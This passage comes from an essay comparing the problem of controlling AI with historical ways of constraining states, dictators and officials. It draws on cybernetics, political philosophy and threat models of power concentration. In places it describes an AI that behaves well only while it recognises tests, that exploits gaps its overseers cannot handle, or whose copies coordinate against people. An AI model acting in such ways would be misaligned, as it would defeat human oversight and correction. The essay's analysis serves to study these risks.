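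People may also keep their votes and property after work ends. Retired people vote, own houses and receive pensions that governments hesitate to cut. But the state needs their children as workers and soldiers, and those children expect to grow old themselves. The example of retired people therefore shows only that people who aren't useful can keep their rights in a society that still needs most people.

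The more serious objection is that democracies may respond before the strong stop needing the weak. Voters could, for example, tax AI companies or forbid the army to replace its soldiers with machines. Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable either, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it. Any plan has to use the leverage people have now to secure something that will last when they have less.

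### Owning part of the machines

People who lose their wages could live on shares in AI companies or data centres. Alaska has tried something similar since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Voters then elected a successor who promised to restore it, but he could not get the full amount through the legislature.

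Alaskans could at least fight over the money in elections and courts. A government that no longer feared its citizens could cancel their shares, so someone other than the owners has to enforce ownership.

Ownership can also lose its value as a source of power. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. To keep power through ownership, people would have to own whatever was growing fastest, and continue to do so as that changed.

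Control over computing power would give people more leverage than dividends would. A person who holds one share among millions cannot switch off a data centre, but a city or a union that ran its own could refuse to let the government use it, and could give its members AI that no large company controlled. Data centres are easy to find and seize, though, so this would work best if they were spread over several countries so that no one government could take them all.

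### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If machines replace soldiers and officials, developers could train them to refuse orders that a conscientious soldier would refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against helping with a coup, and audits to look for secret loyalties.

Such machines could be more reliable than people. If copies of one model filled all ten commanders' posts and the model refused unlawful orders 95 per cent of the time, a coup would succeed in 5 per cent of cases instead of 11. But anybody who could secretly retrain that model would change all ten commanders at once, whereas a plotter facing ten people has to win over each one. The safeguard therefore depends on who can alter the model. Any change could require the approval of parliament, the courts and outside auditors, but they would also need technical means to detect unapproved changes.

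Somebody also has to decide what is unlawful. A ruler with an obedient legislature could change the law first and then give a legal order. Developers might tell the AI to follow deeper constitutional principles instead, but then it would be judging its superiors, and people would find it harder to correct the AI if it judged badly.

A narrower rule would avoid some of this conflict. The AI could refuse the order and report it to several independent bodies, but not resist if people switched it off. The ruler could still replace it with a machine that obeyed, but that would take time, and others would know what he was doing.

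### Limits set in advance

While governments still need people, those people could also write limits on AI into law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI may own, and taxing its revenues to support people and their work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that keeps strict rules may fall behind one that doesn't.

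A law does not preserve the power of the people who passed it. In Weingast's game, the sovereign respects both groups because together they can overthrow him. If he acquired machines that made their resistance hopeless, he would take from both, even if everyone agreed on what the constitution said.

The most useful limits may therefore be those that keep the strong dependent on people. A law could require many human officers, in separate chains of command, to approve any use of armed force inside the country, and require weapons to be built to enforce this rule. The government would then have to keep the consent of the officers, who could refuse. The officers would also have to watch for attempts to remove the rule, since a government could buy weapons that don't enforce it.

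Prussia's debt law similarly made the king ask an assembly for money, but only when he needed more than he could borrow by other means.

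## Whether states and AI pose the same problem

Much of the advice on controlling AI comes from experience with governments. This advice depends on states and AI being alike in whatever made it work. Freestone, for example, makes the same case for controlling human and machine rulers.

But the two cases may share only what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. Chess, football and patience are all games, yet it is hard to name one feature that every game has. If states and AI are related this loosely, a remedy that works on one may fail on the other.

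### States as superhuman agents

In *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, Micha Elsner argues that a superintelligence would have precedents in history, contrary to a common assumption. Elsner thinks the best candidates for a practical superintelligence are systems made of many agents. States are already such systems, combining the abilities of clerks, engineers and soldiers to do things no individual could. We can therefore learn how superhuman agents behave from the history of states, instead of working everything out from first principles.

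Others have had similar ideas. According to Urbanomic's *Automaticity and the Mystery of State*, Hobbes was the first to describe the state as an artificial person with a will distinct from any member's. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl goes further, saying superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) draws on research about dictatorship and medieval rulers who confiscated the wealth of Jewish lenders.

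Elsner thinks states are a model for two problems familiar from AI research. One is the principal-agent problem, which arises when somebody (the principal) relies on an agent who knows more and may want something else, as voters rely on ministers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economic theory of this problem to AI, along with the law on people who act for others. The other problem is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek power. Monarchies, republics and theocracies have had different aims, but nearly all have sought tax revenue and an army.

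Elsner also looks for remedies in political philosophy, including checks and balances and Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy. Arendt distinguished power, which people have when they act together, from violence, which depends on weapons. A government that loses its people's support loses its power, even if it keeps its weapons. Elsner argues that members' preferences constrain a state in these ways and could constrain an artificial system too. But Arendt wrote in *On Violence* (1970) that robot soldiers might change a government's dependence on its people's support, because one man could then destroy whomever he pleased. Elsner also worries that computers will reduce the number of people who take part in a state's decisions.

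Competition between states also helps drive the development of dangerous AI. A government that fears a rival's AI has a reason to build its own before anyone knows how to control it. *AI Researchers Don’t Understand the State*, a 2026 forum post, criticises researchers who treat AI development as a contest between companies in which governments play little part. Any company that wanted to stop every careless developer would have to gain control of every government, and governments would be unlikely to let it.

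The influence of states and AI on each other is a good reason to study them together, but it does not show that they are alike, since burglars and the police also influence each other. Elsner's comparison works best for AI systems with many different members, because a single model has no ministers or provinces that might disagree with it. The comparison may become more useful as AI agents increasingly work with people and with one another. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that, for this reason, alignment can no longer be treated as a property of an isolated model.

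### Control as setting and reaching goals

Cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves, is another way to connect the two cases. Chin and colleagues use it to define control broadly as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it, though a state can be both. For example, the United States set itself the goal of putting a man on the moon, and up to 400,000 workers carried it out.

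In their account, an entity needs four things to be in control. The table applies them to an army and an AI.

| Requirement | Parliament overseeing an army | People overseeing an AI |
|---|---|---|
| It can set and change goals | It decides what the army is for | They can give the AI a task and withdraw it |
| It can observe, decide and intervene, over and over | It gets honest reports and acts on them | They see what the AI did and correct it |
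| It has enough different responses | It can do more than fund or disband the army | They can do more than leave the AI on or switch it off |
| The parts work towards compatible goals | Officers carry out its orders | Monitoring programs serve the people who use them |

The third requirement comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who called it the law of requisite variety. Suppose an agent can cause 12 kinds of trouble and its overseers have 3 responses. If each response leads to a different outcome for each kind of trouble, at most 3 of the 12 kinds can end in the same outcome. The overseers therefore cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4.

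How often the controller checks also matters. Chin and colleagues point out that a heating system that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room comfortable, and that a society might no longer count as democratic if its elections were too far apart. Similarly, inspecting an AI once a month would be too infrequent if it could do a great deal of damage in a day.

However, this account is weak evidence that states and AI pose the same problem, because it fits thermostats and delivery companies just as well. Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, a capable AI or a general might learn which kinds of trouble its overseers cannot handle and deliberately cause one of them. Chin and colleagues leave such strategic situations to further work.

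Economists have begun to fill this gap. *What transactive energy already knows* describes a framework by Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris for governing an agent whose abilities and aims nobody can fully observe. The framework relies only on preferences, beliefs and incentives, so in principle it could apply to a minister as well as to an AI. But some remedies depend on what the agent is made of and how it came to exist, which such a general theory leaves out.

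### Where the two cases differ

The table lists six differences and how each affects the five answers to the control problem.

| Difference | Weakens | Strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| A state consists of people it rules, but an AI need not | Coalitions, dependence, divided government | None |
| An AI can multiply by copying | Coalitions | Rival AIs, if people have one they trust |
| Copies can easily act in concert | Divided government, rival AIs | None |
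| An AI can work much faster than people | Agreed limits, divided government | Rival AIs |
| Ordinary penalties may not affect an AI | Coalitions, agreed limits | None |
| People can build, train, inspect and test an AI before it has power | None | Agreed limits, divided government, rival AIs |

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Those people can change sides. A deserter who joins the opposition shifts the balance by twice his strength, because one side loses it and the other gains it. If a ruler has a strength of 9 and his opponents have 7, two deserters with a strength of 1 each leave the ruler with 7 and his opponents with 9. Replacing these people with machines that stayed loyal would remove the threat of desertion and of strikes. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could eventually do every task an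 institution needs to survive.

Divided government also relies on officeholders being members of the society they govern. *The Federalist 57*, usually attributed to Madison, argues that representatives will hesitate to pass oppressive laws because they and their friends will have to live under them. An AI that helped to govern would not have to live under its laws as representatives do. But AI still needs people to make its chips and run its power stations, so for now it differs only partly from a state in this respect.

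An AI's ability to copy itself mainly threatens people's advantage in numbers. Ten people with a strength of 1 each can stop an AI with a strength of 3, but if it doubles twice, the four copies have a combined strength of 12 and the people lose. A coalition would therefore have to guard the computers on which new copies could run. Copying also removes the opportunity that subjects get when a dictator dies. Stalin's colleagues could make a fresh start in 1953, but an AI does not age, and a backup can replace a deleted copy. But people can also copy an AI that helps them.

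Madison could rely on officials having separate careers and ambitions. Copies of one model may have no conflicting ambitions, so developers would have to create that conflict.

National parliaments in the European Union have eight weeks to object to a draft law. An AI that worked a hundred times as fast as a person could do about fifteen years of human work in that time. At that speed, people would have little chance to notice a violation, consult one another and respond. A rival AI could respond quickly enough, and so could a simple automatic limit, such as a program that blocks an AI's payments once it has spent a certain amount.

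Many human penalties, such as ridicule or a bad reputation, may not work on AI. According to *Governing AI Agents*, paying an AI for good conduct might not change how it pursues its goals, and it is unclear how anyone could impose fines or social sanctions on it. People can still fine the company that runs the AI, but this helps only while the company can control the AI.

The last and most encouraging difference is that developers can test an AI in ways that nobody can test a politician. They can do something close to making a thousand copies of it and secretly offering each one a bribe. Suppose an agent accepts one bribe in a hundred. A thousand independent offers will almost certainly expose it, while a politician who is equally corruptible and has received twenty offers has an 82 per cent chance of having accepted none. Developers can also examine an AI's internal workings, retrain it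 and restore an earlier version.

They can do much of this while the AI is still weak, before the stage at which, according to Rost, the usual checks begin to fail together. But they may learn no more from a thousand tests than from one if the AI recognises the tests and behaves well until they end. Forethought thinks that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people, but expects that delegating to AI could eventually become far more reliable.

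Testing and training help an AI's developer at least as much as they help everyone else. A developer who can train an AI to be honest may also be able to train it to serve the developer alone, whereas no king could directly change what his ministers wanted. Testing and training support decentralised control only if outsiders can also inspect the AI and no one can change it without their consent.

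### A parody about dictators

In 2024 a parody on the forum LessWrong applied the arguments of a report on AI catastrophe to dictators of large countries. It argues that the army, the industries and the other parts of such a country are good at pursuing goals, and that changing circumstances keep shifting power among them. It adds that fear is an imprecise way to secure loyalty and that no dictator can watch everybody. The parody concludes that rebellion is inevitable, so we should find hardly any dictators in any period of history.

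There have been many dictators, and some keep power into old age, even though the millions of people they control would easily defeat them if they acted together. Of about 55 authoritarian leaders in 2015, 11 were at least 69. The parody therefore shows that imperfect loyalty and imperfect oversight are not enough to guarantee overthrow.

A dictator usually controls his subjects by keeping them from acting together. His success is evidence for Drexler's idea that people could control many AIs by limiting what the AIs tell one another. It is poor evidence that people could control a single AI far more capable than they are, or a million copies that all made the same decision, because a dictator's subjects are about as intelligent as he is and he can set them against one another.

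The number of dictators is also weak evidence of how safe any one of them is. If a dictator has a 5 per cent chance of being overthrown each year, he has a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. There will still be many dictators at any time if new ones replace those who fall. People who lost control to an AI might not get a second chance. The original report called catastrophe only the default outcome, which leaves room for exceptions, while the parody called rebellion inevitable.

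The parody compares people who control AI to a dictator, so it would offer little comfort even if the comparison were perfect. A dictator's rule is the kind of control by one master that the weak are trying to avoid. Dictators also often prefer loyal officials to competent ones and make worse decisions as a result. Companies that compete to sell the most capable AI may be unwilling to give up capability for loyalty.

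### Concepts that nobody can write down

*The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context* places AI within a different general problem, which is that people can usually recognise whether something is fair or harmful but cannot write a rule that captures every case. The essay calls concepts of this kind "thick" and finds them in philosophy, statistics and law. It compares a powerful AI to a genie that does exactly what it is told, so that if someone wishes for a tonne of gold, the gold may land on top of them.

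Its legal example is a story that the philosopher Lon Fuller published in 1949. Five explorers are trapped in a cave, and four of them survive by killing and eating the fifth. Their country's law imposes the death penalty on anyone who wilfully takes a life, so it seems to condemn the survivors. But read literally, it also condemns the executioner, and then whoever executes him. Nobody reads it that way, because judges apply their own judgment as well as the text. Lawmakers often deliberately rely on that judgment when they use words like "reasonable".

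This generalisation concerns how to specify what an agent should do, not whether anyone can stop it. James II knew that Parliament wanted him to raise money only with its consent. He raised money without it anyway, and a clearer explanation of the rule would not have stopped him. Conversely, a weak machine may badly misunderstand its instructions, but its owner can switch it off and try again. Because modern AI systems learn concepts from examples and no longer need every rule written out, they may understand quite well what people mean by "reasonable", but that does not ensure they will act accordingly.

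Thick concepts make control harder in one respect, because people cannot easily agree beforehand to resist acts that nobody can define. One remedy is to judge decisions as they arise. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes holding AI accountable much as we do unelected officials. Even without a complete definition of good health policy, people typically have good reason to accept a public health official's decisions if elected bodies oversee her indirectly and she can give reasonable justifications that those affected can contest.

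This works for a health official partly because a court can overrule her and the police will enforce its ruling. An AI stronger than the police could ignore the court.
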